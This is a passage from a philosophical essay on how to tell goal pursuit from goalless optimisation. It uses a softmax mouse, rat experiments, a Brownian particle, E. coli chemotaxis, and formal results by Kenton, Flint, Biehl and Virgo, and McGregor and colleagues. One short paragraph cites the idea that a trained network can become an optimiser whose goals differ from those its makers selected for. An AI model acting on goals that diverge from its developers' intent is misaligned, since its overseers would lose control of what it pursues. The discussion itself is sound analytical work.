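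A fall to 65% would be harder to interpret. The mouse might act out of habit on half of its trials and for the sake of the cheese on the rest, or it might still like cheese a little. With β at ln 2, we would expect 65% if getting the cheese were now 0.89 better than missing it, down from 2 before. An experimenter can help to distinguish these explanations by putting the cheese in front of the mouse and seeing how much it eats.

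To test Dickinson's other condition, experimenters leave the reward as it is and break its link with the action. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance when it doesn't. The experimenter then introduces the same 5% chance in any second when the rat doesn't press. Pressing is as likely to be followed by a pellet as before, but the rat would get just as many pellets without pressing. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should therefore press less.

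Dutech, Coutureau and Marchand (2011), in *A reinforcement learning approach to instrumental contingency degradation in rats*, note that rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, do not adapt in this way. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, damage to another area, the insular cortex, makes rats less sensitive to a loss in the value of the reward but leaves them sensitive to a broken link. Tracking an outcome's value and tracking what brings it about therefore seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms, and an animal can lose one ability without losing the other.

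Okasha thinks it is too strict to require that an animal be able to learn that a different action now brings food, because an animal without this ability might still act on a desire and a belief. Okasha would instead count behaviour as goal-directed if it is so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible, and admits that this criterion is vaguer.

### Changing what actions do

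The idea behind these experiments also applies to machines and companies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

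Kenton and colleagues also use a mouse as their example. It stands on the middle of three squares, and the floor is icy. With probability 0.75, the mouse ends up on the side it aims for; otherwise, it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it aims left, the probability is 0.3.

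Now suppose we intervene so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should start aiming left. It should also switch if we instead keep the cheese's original odds and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time, because aiming left is then the best way to end up on the right.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If we moved the cheese on a single trial and gave the mouse no sign of it, its carrying on as before would prove nothing. The experimenter therefore makes the change on every trial, waits until the mouse has finished learning, and then measures its policy.

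Further interventions can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose we deliver the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the state of the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. We can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, it must have been responding to them because of what its choice would bring about. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into a procedure and prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals.

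One assumption is that agents always choose the best policy available, which excludes a softmax mouse. The experiment still makes sense for such a mouse, and we may even learn more from it. Suppose the mouse aims right 80% of the time when the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Under the softmax rule, it will aim right 59% of the time if we lower that probability to 0.6, and 20% of the time if we lower it to 0.1. A perfectly rational mouse would always aim right at both 0.9 and 0.6, so we would learn nothing about it from the smaller change.

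The experimenter never looks inside the mouse, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) helps to connect the procedure to internal causes. It describes how to recover a model of the world from an optimal agent's policies under many interventions, by finding the points at which the agent's best action changes. Suppose our mouse can have a crumb worth 0.3 for certain or try for a piece of cheese worth 1, which it will miss if it slips. We gradually raise the probability that the cheese is there, and the mouse switches from the crumb to the cheese when that probability reaches 0.4. It is therefore acting as if it had a 75% chance of keeping its footing, since 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the mouse gets many such choices right, information about the ice must be affecting what it does.

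### Reading internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo begin with a machine whose workings we know and ask whether we can interpret its internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent tries to collect rewards over time with incomplete information about the state of the world.

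The interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the different ways the world might be. It has to meet two conditions. First, each input must move the machine to a state whose belief matches the result of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Second, the machine's output in each state must be the best action for an agent with that belief and some particular goal.

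A mouse with a poor nose might sniff several times before it sets off. Each sniff has an 80% chance of correctly indicating which side the cheese is on. A counter in the mouse's brain goes up by one for a smell from the right and down by one for a smell from the left. We can interpret a count of 0 as a belief that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a count of 1 as 80% confidence that it is on the right, and a count of 2 as 94% confidence. Bayes' rule gives these same figures, and a smell from the left at a count of 2 correctly brings the mouse back to 80%. If the mouse goes right when the count is positive and left when it is negative, its actions are also the best ones for getting the cheese.

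The beliefs need not be true. If a draught always carried the smell to the wrong end of the corridor, the mouse would reason just as consistently but keep missing the cheese. The machine also never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo show that the definition applies to something by constructing a machine from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability of a hidden condition. The machine switches from one action to the other at 0.1188.

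The definition leaves almost no room for stochastic choice. The machine may move to its next state at random, but every state it might move to must carry the same belief, and the state fixes the action. Chance therefore makes no difference to what the machine does after a given series of inputs, unless they include an input that the interpretation treats as impossible, after which the definition allows any behaviour. A mouse with a perfect nose that goes towards the cheese only 80% of the time does not qualify, because it would have to do different things with the same belief. Biehl and Virgo recognise that other choices may suit other systems, and one could replace the requirement to take the best action with a softmax rule.

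One could also count the source of the randomness as an input. Suppose that on one trial in five the mouse feels a twinge in its leg, which we interpret as convincing it that the cheese is on the other side. Under this interpretation, the mouse always acts optimally given its beliefs, though those beliefs are sometimes silly. The interpretation is strange but consistent. Dretske would still ask whether the twinge moves the mouse because of what it represents, which we cannot determine from consistency alone.

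### Creatures without a past

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of our mouse. Philosophers usually tell this story about a man called Swampman. No learning explains how the copy's brain is wired, so on Dretske's account its states represent nothing and it doesn't want cheese. Yet it goes towards cheese 80% of the time, as the original does.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends a common reply to this objection, which is that theories of this kind are empirical attempts to discover what representation is, and intuitions about imaginary creatures are not good evidence about that. Chemists were similarly entitled to conclude that something could look and taste like water without being water.

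The reply is fair, but it would be more convincing if the missing history affected what the copy did. If we made the copy ill with cheese, it would start to avoid cheese, and it would pass every other test that the original passes. Dretske could say that because it had then learned something, it was beginning to acquire goals. But we would predict and influence the copy in the same way as it acquired them. I think it is better to separate the claim that goals are internal causes from the claim that only a history can give those causes their content. The experiments on rats support the first claim without requiring the second.

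### Goals with no single location

If goals are internal causes, we might expect to find them somewhere inside the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a case in which this is difficult, an actor-critic system, which is a learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Their procedure for identifying agents finds two in this system. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. Neither has the goal of getting reward, although the system as a whole does get reward. If we describe the system in less detail, as one thing that acts and receives rewards, the procedure finds a single agent whose goal is reward.

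A defender of internal causes can accept this. A mouse's hunger may involve thousands of cells, none of which is hungry, and still make the mouse more likely to turn towards cheese. The cause only has to be something we can change and, by doing so, change behaviour. A bigger problem for the view is that we choose the level of description. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables can determine whether their procedure finds any agent at all, and this choice also affects MEG scores. Appealing to internal causes therefore doesn't make the attribution of goals independent of the observer.

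Sometimes it does matter where the cause of a behaviour is. Okasha describes ants infected with a parasite, the liver fluke. An infected ant forages like any other, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent, even in the loose evolutionary sense, only if its traits mostly serve a single overall goal. The climb serves the fluke, so someone who looked for its purpose in the ant's life would not understand it.

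### Habit and design

Portia spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles. Experiments reviewed by Okasha found that the spider follows a rule of thumb based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. Its behaviour looks like planning because it seems to scan the route first and carries on when the prey is out of sight. An intervention revealed the rule, and some other animals may seem to plan only because nobody has yet found the intervention that would show they don't.

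Habits raise a different problem. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may, after long training, keep pressing when it no longer wants the food. By Dickinson's standard, the pressing no longer has a goal. By Dretske's, it arguably still does, because what the rat's brain states indicated during training explains why its brain is wired as it is. Dretske's standard concerns how the cause of the behaviour came to be there, while Dickinson's concerns what that cause responds to now. Dickinson's is therefore the better guide to what the rat currently wants.

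Kenton and colleagues face the same issue with machines. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by their definition the thermostat is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. They make a similar point about programs trained by reward, whose policies are usually fixed after training. Such a policy will not adapt if the program's actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is a sensible way to describe a thermostat, though it means that the goal belongs partly to the designers.

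An engineer could also build a mechanical mouse to pass the tests. It might contain a table of what to do after each change an experimenter could think of, including an entry for cheese that has made it ill. Like Block's conversation machine, it would behave correctly without containing anything that deserved to be called a desire. Okasha accepts that no list of behavioural criteria will settle every case, and that if something behaved in every possible way as if it had beliefs and desires, no experiment on its behaviour could show that it lacked them. Looking inside the mechanical mouse would help, because its table would need a separate entry for poisoned cheese in every corridor, whereas a real mouse that has stopped wanting cheese needs only that one change to behave differently in all of them.

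## Telling goal pursuit from optimisation that has no goal

Imagine a particle in a liquid, small enough for the surrounding molecules to jostle it about. It can rest in either of two wells, and now and then a run of kicks carries it over the ridge between them. If the wells have the same shape and their energies differ by kT ln 4, the particle spends 80% of its time in the lower one. Here T is the temperature, k is a constant of nature, and kT measures how strong the kicks are. Nobody supposes that the particle wants to be in the lower well. Yet its 80% comes from the same formula as the 80% of the softmax mouse in the corridor:

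P(well) = exp(−E(well) / kT) / Σ exp(−E(well) / kT)

E is the energy of a well, and the sum runs over both wells. The terms match one by one.

| Mouse | Particle |
|---|---|
| Utility of an outcome | Energy of a well, with the sign reversed |
| β | 1/kT |
| β × gap in utility = ln 2 × 2 = ln 4 | Gap in energy / kT = ln 4 |
| Sum over the available actions | Sum over the wells |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Is in the lower well 80% of the time |

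Doubling the temperature lowers the particle's figure to 67%, and halving β does the same to the mouse's. The mouse's policy maximises expected utility plus a multiple of the policy's entropy. The particle's probabilities minimise average energy minus a multiple of their entropy, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. If we called the particle's position its decision, its MEG would be 0.19 nats, the same as the mouse's. So either the particle has a goal to the same degree as the mouse, or having a goal depends on something besides these probabilities.

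### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose by how a thing behaves, whatever it is made of. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

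The paper first separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards a final condition, and a roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, and it steers by negative feedback, meaning that signals from the target control its course by showing how far off it is.

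Under this account, some systems that miss their goal still count as pursuing it. A machine that chases a moving light may overcorrect and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings further and further as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. We would expect this kind of miss only from something that was correcting its course. The account also allows for degrees of sophistication, from an amoeba that follows whatever attracts it to a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be.

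The particle's behaviour is passive, because the liquid supplies the energy for all its movements, but that is a poor reason to deny it a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since rising air carries it, and the bird may well be looking for prey. The particle even has something like negative feedback. If it moves a little way from the bottom of a well, the slope pushes it back, and the push gets stronger with distance.

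### Basins of attraction

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a more general account, which doesn't require us to separate the optimiser from what it optimises. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error score (x² − 2)². If we overwrite the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint says the first guess can be any number, but not every number is in the basin that leads to 1.414. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, which has an equally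 good score, and from 100 the steps are so large that the guess diverges.

A team of builders is part of an optimising system, since they will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down overnight. A satellite is not, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A ball in a valley barely qualifies, because it will roll back to the bottom if we move it, but a barrier would stop it. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom would get it past the barrier too.

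This comparison makes a good case for treating goal pursuit as a kind of dynamics. Between the ball alone and the ball with its robot, we can imagine a long series of systems, each able to recover from a few more disturbances than the last, with no obvious point at which goals appear. We also don't have to find a part of the system that does the pursuing. A tree that is cut down may grow a new trunk from the stump, but we can't divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint counts the tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. Someone who wants to explain goals as dynamics can add that agents are the optimising systems that recover from the most disturbances.

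The particle fits this account if we let the target be a set of probabilities. Suppose it hops out of the upper well four times a minute on average, and out of the lower well once a minute. If we start it in the upper well, the chance of finding it in the lower one is 51% after 12 seconds and 79% after a minute, and then settles at 80%. If we start it in the lower well, the chance falls from 100% to 80%, so the probabilities settle at the same values wherever we put the particle.

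Older theories of this kind, which Tugby (2024) reviews in *The property of goal-directedness*, require behaviour to be "plastic" and "persistent". Plastic behaviour reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent behaviour makes up for disturbances. These theories have trouble with goals that a system never reaches. For example, a cat may crouch at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. We can't easily explain its goal by saying that it would catch a mouse if one appeared, because its owner might offer it salmon at that moment and it would lose interest. It would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it isn't waiting for cream.

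Tugby points out that philosophers have met the same problem with dispositions, such as a wire's being live. The wire is live even if a device would cut off the power the instant anything touched it. Tugby therefore suggests that goal-directedness is itself a disposition, a real property that explains what a system would do in various circumstances and is not merely a summary of those facts. This account fits the mouse, because a system can have a disposition without always showing it. Tugby mentions a proposal that the system need only show the disposition in a suitable proportion of cases, and 80% may well be enough.

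But the particle is disposed to be in the lower well just as often. Tugby would ask how plastic and persistent the disposition is, but accepts that with a low threshold, most or even all dispositions will count as goal-directed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding a condition meant to rule out whatever follows from simple physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Okasha finds the condition obscure and thinks no theory of this kind has managed to exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process, and allow for goals that are never reached.

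### Bottle caps and livers

Under another definition, based on results, a thing optimises some quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were absent or did something random. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than would stay there otherwise, but it is a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan would earn no money without a working liver, but the liver is not trying to increase Filan's bank balance. Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that we could recognise an optimiser without running it.

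Flint replies that the bottle cap is not an optimising system because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in, which seems right. The reply about the liver is less satisfying. Flint says that the person and the economy together make up an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. But when we ask whether the mouse wants the cheese, we are asking about the mouse, not about the mouse, the cheese and the corridor together. Flint does allow that some systems divide more cleanly than others into a part that steers and a part that is steered. The robot and its ball divide cleanly, as do the mouse and its corridor, but it is hard to see how to divide the particle from the slopes that push it.

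The test by results can also miss real pursuit. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of thought experiment from debates about moral responsibility. In a version with our mouse, an experimenter stands ready to carry it to the cheese whenever it turns the wrong way. The mouse will get the cheese whatever it does, so its efforts make no difference to the result, but it may be trying as hard as ever. (MEG would give it a score of zero, for the same reason.)

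Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that using the word "optimisation" for both selection and control causes confusion. A selection process tries many options, scores each, and keeps the best, so trying a bad option does little harm. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, so every move affects the result. A chess program does both, since it searches through thousands of possible moves to choose the one it makes.

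Some researchers call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it stores. This definition excludes bottle caps, but Demski points out that it also excludes plants, and probably missiles that steer by a formula. Demski thinks systems begin to resemble agents before they contain any such search. It would be odd to say that our mouse wants the cheese only if it compares imagined routes.

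Demski's first example of selection is simulated annealing, a method modelled on the behaviour of particles in a cooling metal. The program holds one option and compares it with another. It always switches to a better option and sometimes switches to a worse one, though less often the worse it is. If there are only two options and the program accepts a move to the worse one a quarter of the time, it will hold the better one 80% of the time, the same share of time that the particle spends in the lower well. Unlike the particle, the program works out an option's score before moving to it, but the score is there because a programmer wanted something.

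We must also distinguish what a selection process favours from what its products pursue. Suppose that one kind of mouse leaves 10% more offspring than another. If the two kinds start out equally common, the first will make up 81% of the population after 15 generations. The softmax rule gives the same figure if β is the number of generations and each kind's utility is the logarithm of its average number of offspring. Yet the mice need not care about having offspring, since the more successful kind may just like cheese more. Okasha accepts the usual view among biologists that evolution itself has no goal, although it produces organisms that behave as if they had one.

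The same goes for machine learning. Gradient descent, the method of repeated nudging that found the square root of 2, can also adjust the numbers inside a neural network until the network does well on some measure. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, explains on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the resulting network may itself be an optimiser, and that its goals may differ from the ones its makers used to select it. The network may also have no goal, like the bottle cap.

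### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* lies somewhere between the particle and the mouse. It swims by rotating six to eight thin filaments called flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, they bundle together and drive the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, they fly apart and the cell "tumbles", ending up pointing in a new direction.

When nothing nearby attracts the bacterium, a run lasts about 1 second on average and a tumble about 0.1 seconds, according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, and the chance of a tumble hardly depends on the time since the last one. The average change of direction is 68°, compared with 90° if every new direction were equally likely. *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope* followed 2,551 cells and found somewhat shorter runs (0.64 seconds), longer tumbles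 (0.19 seconds) and a smaller average turn (57°).

The cell can't turn towards food. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* explains that the cell compares the present concentration of an attractive chemical with the concentration a little earlier, and keeps running if it is rising. When Howard Berg and Douglas Brown first tracked single cells in 1972, they found that runs towards higher concentrations were longer than runs towards lower ones. Runs towards lower concentrations lasted about as long as runs with no chemical present. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* reproduces this last result with a model of the cell's signalling. So the bacterium delays tumbling when the concentration is rising, but doesn't tumble sooner than usual when it is falling.

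*Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* reports that in earlier studies runs up the gradient lasted about 1.5 times as long as runs down it. The difference was smaller among the paper's own 23 cells, which belonged to another species, and some showed no difference. If runs average 1 second down the gradient and 1.5 seconds up it, the tumbling rates are 1 per second and 0.67 per second. In any tenth of a second, the cell then has a 9.5% chance of starting to tumble when going down and a 6.4% chance when going up.

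This small difference is enough to get the cell to food. If the cell could swim only straight up or straight down the gradient, and each tumble picked either direction at random, it would spend 60% of its swimming time going up, which is how often a softmax mouse with a β of about 0.2 would go towards the cheese. Berg (1988) describes a cell that swam at about 20 micrometres per second. At that speed, our simplified cell would climb nearly 4 micrometres each second, which is more than its own length. A real cell climbs more slowly, because most of its runs go partly sideways.

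Biologists readily say that *E. coli* makes inferences and has goals, although they model it as an ordinary dynamical system. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, says that the cell intuitively seems to be acting as an agent, but that we have no good way to get from the low-level dynamics to a description of it as one.

### Five criteria

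The systems discussed so far suggest five possible signs that a system has a goal: it recovers from disturbance, it can reach the same end by many routes, it is sensitive to the consequences of its actions, it acts on a model that can be wrong, and we can change its goal without changing its means of pursuing it.

Recovery from disturbance doesn't distinguish the particle from the mouse, since the particle returns to its 80% wherever we put it. Natural selection also passes this test. If a breeder makes a useful gene rare, the gene becomes common again once the breeder stops. Reaching one end by many routes is only a slightly better test. Wings evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, and no two bacteria take the same path to food. The particle can cross the ridge at any point, but it has no other flexibility. If we raise the ridge by kT ln 10, crossings become ten times rarer in both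 directions and the 80% stays the same, whereas a mouse that found a wall across its corridor might look for a way round.

If we raise the lower well until it is the higher one, the particle will soon spend most of its time in the other well. This doesn't show that the particle is sensitive to consequences, because raising the well changes the slopes that push it. To change only what its movements lead to, we could leave the slopes alone and move the particle to the upper well every time it reached the bottom of the lower one. It would roll down again exactly as before. A mouse carried to the far end of the corridor every time it was about to reach the cheese would eventually give up or try something else.

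Natural selection responds to consequences only once they have affected reproduction. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males that carry it produce no sperm with a Y chromosome, which leaves them with far fewer viable sperm. The variant spread because this benefits the chromosome, even though it harms the fly. The prospect of the species running short of males would not slow the spread of such a variant.

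*E. coli* responds to whether its swimming is raising the concentration around it. But if the chemical stopped being useful to the cell, the mechanism described above would keep the cell swimming towards it, and only evolution could correct the rule. A mouse that could only turn towards the smell of cheese would be in much the same position, so the mouse we compare with the particle must be able to pass the tests of reward and outcome that rats have passed.

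The mouse can also be wrong. If we move the cheese but leave its smell behind, the mouse will go to the wrong end. The particle can't make this mistake, because it is pushed by the actual slope at its location. Natural selection can't either, because it acts on the offspring that organisms actually have. *E. coli* is harder to classify. If an experimenter raises the concentration of food everywhere at once, the cell will get the same signal as if it were swimming towards food and will delay tumbling, although no direction is better than any other. This is an error of a sort, but comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago is about as simple as a model could be.

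Flint calls the last criterion "retargetability". By changing a few cells of a robot's memory, we can make it take a vase to a different place with the same skill. If our mouse is thirsty instead of hungry, it can use what it knows about the corridor to find water. But natural selection also meets this criterion, since a breeder who decides which sheep reproduce can use the same process to get woollier sheep or leaner ones. So does the square-root program, which will find the root of 3 if we change one digit. *E. coli* should meet it too, because connecting a different receptor to the same signalling system would make the cell swim towards a different chemical.

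To redirect the particle, we normally have to reshape its wells. But if the particle is electrically charged and an electric field makes one well lower than the other, reversing its charge would swap the 80% and the 20%. It would be strange to say that we had given the particle a new goal, apparently because it had no means of finding its way to the old one and just went where the forces pushed it.

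| Criterion | Particle | Mouse | Natural selection | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches one end by many routes | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is sensitive to the consequences of its actions | No | Yes | Only after they affect reproduction | Only the immediate ones |
| Acts through a model that can be wrong | No | Yes | No | Barely |
| Can have its goal changed while its means-finding stays | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

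Sensitivity to consequences and having a model that can be wrong best distinguish the mouse from both the particle and natural selection, so moving reliably towards an end is not enough for goal pursuit. Goal pursuit could still be a kind of dynamics, because both criteria concern how a system would behave if we changed something, and a dynamical theory can include such facts. There is probably no sharp line between systems that pursue goals and systems that don't, since the bacterium meets both criteria to a small extent.

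### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle may seem to remove the distinction. Roughly, the principle is that if something keeps itself distinct from its surroundings over time, we can describe it as if its internal states held beliefs about the outside world and it acted to avoid surprise. The surprise of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability. Free energy, in this theory, is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and that a system can reduce without calculating the surprise itself.

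A common complaint is that this is too general to be informative about goals, and the particle shows why someone might think so. Its surprise is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 in the lower well and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 in the upper one. The difference, ln 4, is the energy gap divided by kT. Saying that the particle mostly avoids surprise therefore repeats that it is mostly in the lower well. Anything with stable probabilities spends most of its time in its more probable states, so if avoiding surprise were enough for having a goal, every stable thing would have one.

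A defender can reply that the principle is about systems with an inside, an outside and a boundary between them, and that a simple particle has no internal states to hold beliefs. But this restriction excludes little. McGregor and colleagues note that supporters of the principle have discussed attributing mental states to non-biological systems since the earliest papers. They also point out that, unlike their own "as-if" approach, work on the principle usually looks for one correct set of beliefs for each system, tied to its actual surroundings.

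The defender can also say that the free energy principle allows for differences of degree, because only some systems have internal states that predict the effects of their own actions. A mouse may have such states, and a drop of oil presumably doesn't. This reply is reasonable, but it distinguishes the mouse from the oil by sensitivity to consequences, and we can use that criterion without accepting the principle.

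## Whether behaviour can determine which goal a system has

A mouse that changes its behaviour when its actions stop leading to cheese probably has some goal, but this doesn't tell us which one. Anyone who attributes goals based on behaviour, as Dennett and the economists do, needs behaviour to be better evidence for some goals than for others. Several mathematical results suggest that watching a system for longer may not settle which goal it has, because doubt can remain even if we know exactly what the system would do in every situation.

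### Every system is optimal for something

McGregor and colleagues let an observer attribute to a system any goal for which its behaviour would be optimal in some imagined environment. They model the system as a transducer, which produces an output according to a set of probabilities, takes in an input, and then becomes another transducer, whose probabilities may depend on that output and input. This model describes everything the system would do after any series of inputs, but not its internal workings.

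Our mouse is a transducer that takes in smells and puts out movements. We can couple it to a second transducer, representing the world, that takes in movements and puts out smells. If the second transducer also gives a success signal on some steps, McGregor and colleagues call it a teleo-environment. The mouse can't perceive the signal, but its supposed goal is for the signal to occur at least once. A policy is optimal if no other policy makes this more likely. The teleo-environment need not resemble the mouse's real surroundings, because it describes the world the mouse supposedly thinks it is in and what it supposedly wants there.

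A goal that fits a system's behaviour can be very easy to find. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a "doom" environment, in which every policy has zero chance of success. Since no policy does better than any other, every policy is optimal. We can therefore say of any system, even a tossed coin, that it is doing its best in a hopeless situation.

For a goal to be informative, we might require that the system's policy be the only optimal one for that goal. We could then predict exactly what the system will do from its goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic.

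No random policy meets this condition. Our mouse behaves as if it had drawn one of four fixed rules at random, so its chance of success is the weighted average of theirs. If success means getting the cheese, following the smell always succeeds, always going left or always going right succeeds half the time, and going away from the smell never does, so the average is 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.8. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so whatever the goal, at least one of the rules does as well as the mouse. The same argument works for every random policy, because we can always split one into two others that differ at a single random choice.

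The same argument also implies that the mouse can be optimal only if the four rules do equally well, so left and right must be equally good after either smell. We can then describe the mouse as indifferent to where it goes, but not as wanting the cheese and sometimes making a mistake. McGregor and colleagues can avoid this by comparing a system only with others that share some limitation. A random policy is then sometimes the only optimal one, as it can be for a driver who can't remember how many exits they have passed.

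To prove the other half of the theorem, we construct a world from the policy. Suppose a mouse's policy is always to follow the smell. On each step the world produces a smell at random and gives the success signal with probability 3/4, until the mouse departs from its policy and the world turns into doom. A mouse that never departs from the policy is certain to succeed eventually. A mouse that departed from it on the third move would have a 1 in 64 chance of having had no success by then, and so of never succeeding. Every other policy is therefore worse. The signal can't be certain on any step, because the mouse could then do anything afterwards without lowering its chance of success. Every smell must also remain possible, because the mouse's response to a smell that never occurred would make no difference.

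This goal is constructed to fit the behaviour. It amounts to wanting to do exactly what one does, so we could attribute it to a clock as well as to a mouse. McGregor and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour has no special feature by which we could recognise agents, and they see this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. Orseau and colleagues can answer that they give each candidate goal a weight, and that a goal with the whole policy written into it should get very little weight, but these weights don't come from the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't yet rank attributions, and they doubt that this attribution would often be useful.

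The theorem shows that a goal can pick out a single policy, but other goals could pick out the same one. Following the smell is also the only best policy for a mouse that wants cheese and has one chance to get it. The classic theorems of decision theory recover a person's utilities from their preferences up to simple changes, such as a change of scale, whereas the teleo-environments that single out the same policy may have very little in common.

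### Beliefs that depend on the goal

A teleo-environment combines a belief with a goal, and we can't separate the two by observing behaviour. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system's first step either succeeds and leads to environment X or fails and leads to environment Y, and the system can't tell which has happened. It needs action A to succeed a second time in X, and action B to succeed at all in Y. Even if X has a probability of 0.9, the system should choose B. Only one success counts, so its total chance of success is 0.9 if it chooses A and 1 if it chooses B.

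Suppose a woman wants her brother to hear some news. She has sent him a letter, and there is a 90% chance it reached him. If it did, he has gone home to celebrate, and if it didn't, he is still at work. She should ring him at work. Someone who saw her dial the number would probably conclude that she thinks he is there.

McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering". They prove that if a teleo-environment fits an unlimited system now, it will still fit after the next step, provided we update it as if the system had learned both what it sensed and that it had not yet succeeded. The woman behaves as if she had found out that the letter was lost. We can instead attribute ordinary updating to her if we also change the teleo-environment so that success can come only once. On this account, she thinks her brother is probably at home but that ringing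 him there would achieve nothing. Both accounts predict exactly the same calls, although they attribute different beliefs to her.

### Rewarding randomness

A random policy can be the only best one for an agent that wants something besides success. For example, an agent that maximises expected utility plus entropy follows the softmax rule, as we saw earlier. Allowing goals of this kind gives stochastic systems goals that single out their behaviour, but it gives every other system such a goal too.

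Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and let the utility of action a in state s be ln π(a|s). In each state, an agent with this utility chooses the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) × ln π(a|s) − Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

where the second part is the entropy. The total is 0 if p is the same as π and negative otherwise, because it is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. So π is the only best policy. For our mouse, going towards the smell has a utility of ln 0.8 = −0.22 and going away has a utility of ln 0.2 = −1.61. By going towards it 80% of the time, the mouse gets an average of −0.50 from these utilities and +0.50 from the entropy. If it always went towards the smell, the total would be −0.22, and it would be the same if the mouse tossed a coin.

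The two utilities differ by ln 4, which equals the mouse's β times the difference in utility between having the cheese and missing it. In this corridor, then, the goal fitted to the mouse's behaviour is indistinguishable from wanting cheese. But suppose another mouse turns left 70% of the time because of a stiff leg. The same method assigns it a utility of −0.36 for turning left and −1.20 for turning right, and so treats the effect of its limp as the best possible way to pursue its goal.

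When actions have later effects, there is even more freedom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that we can give each state any value v we like, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

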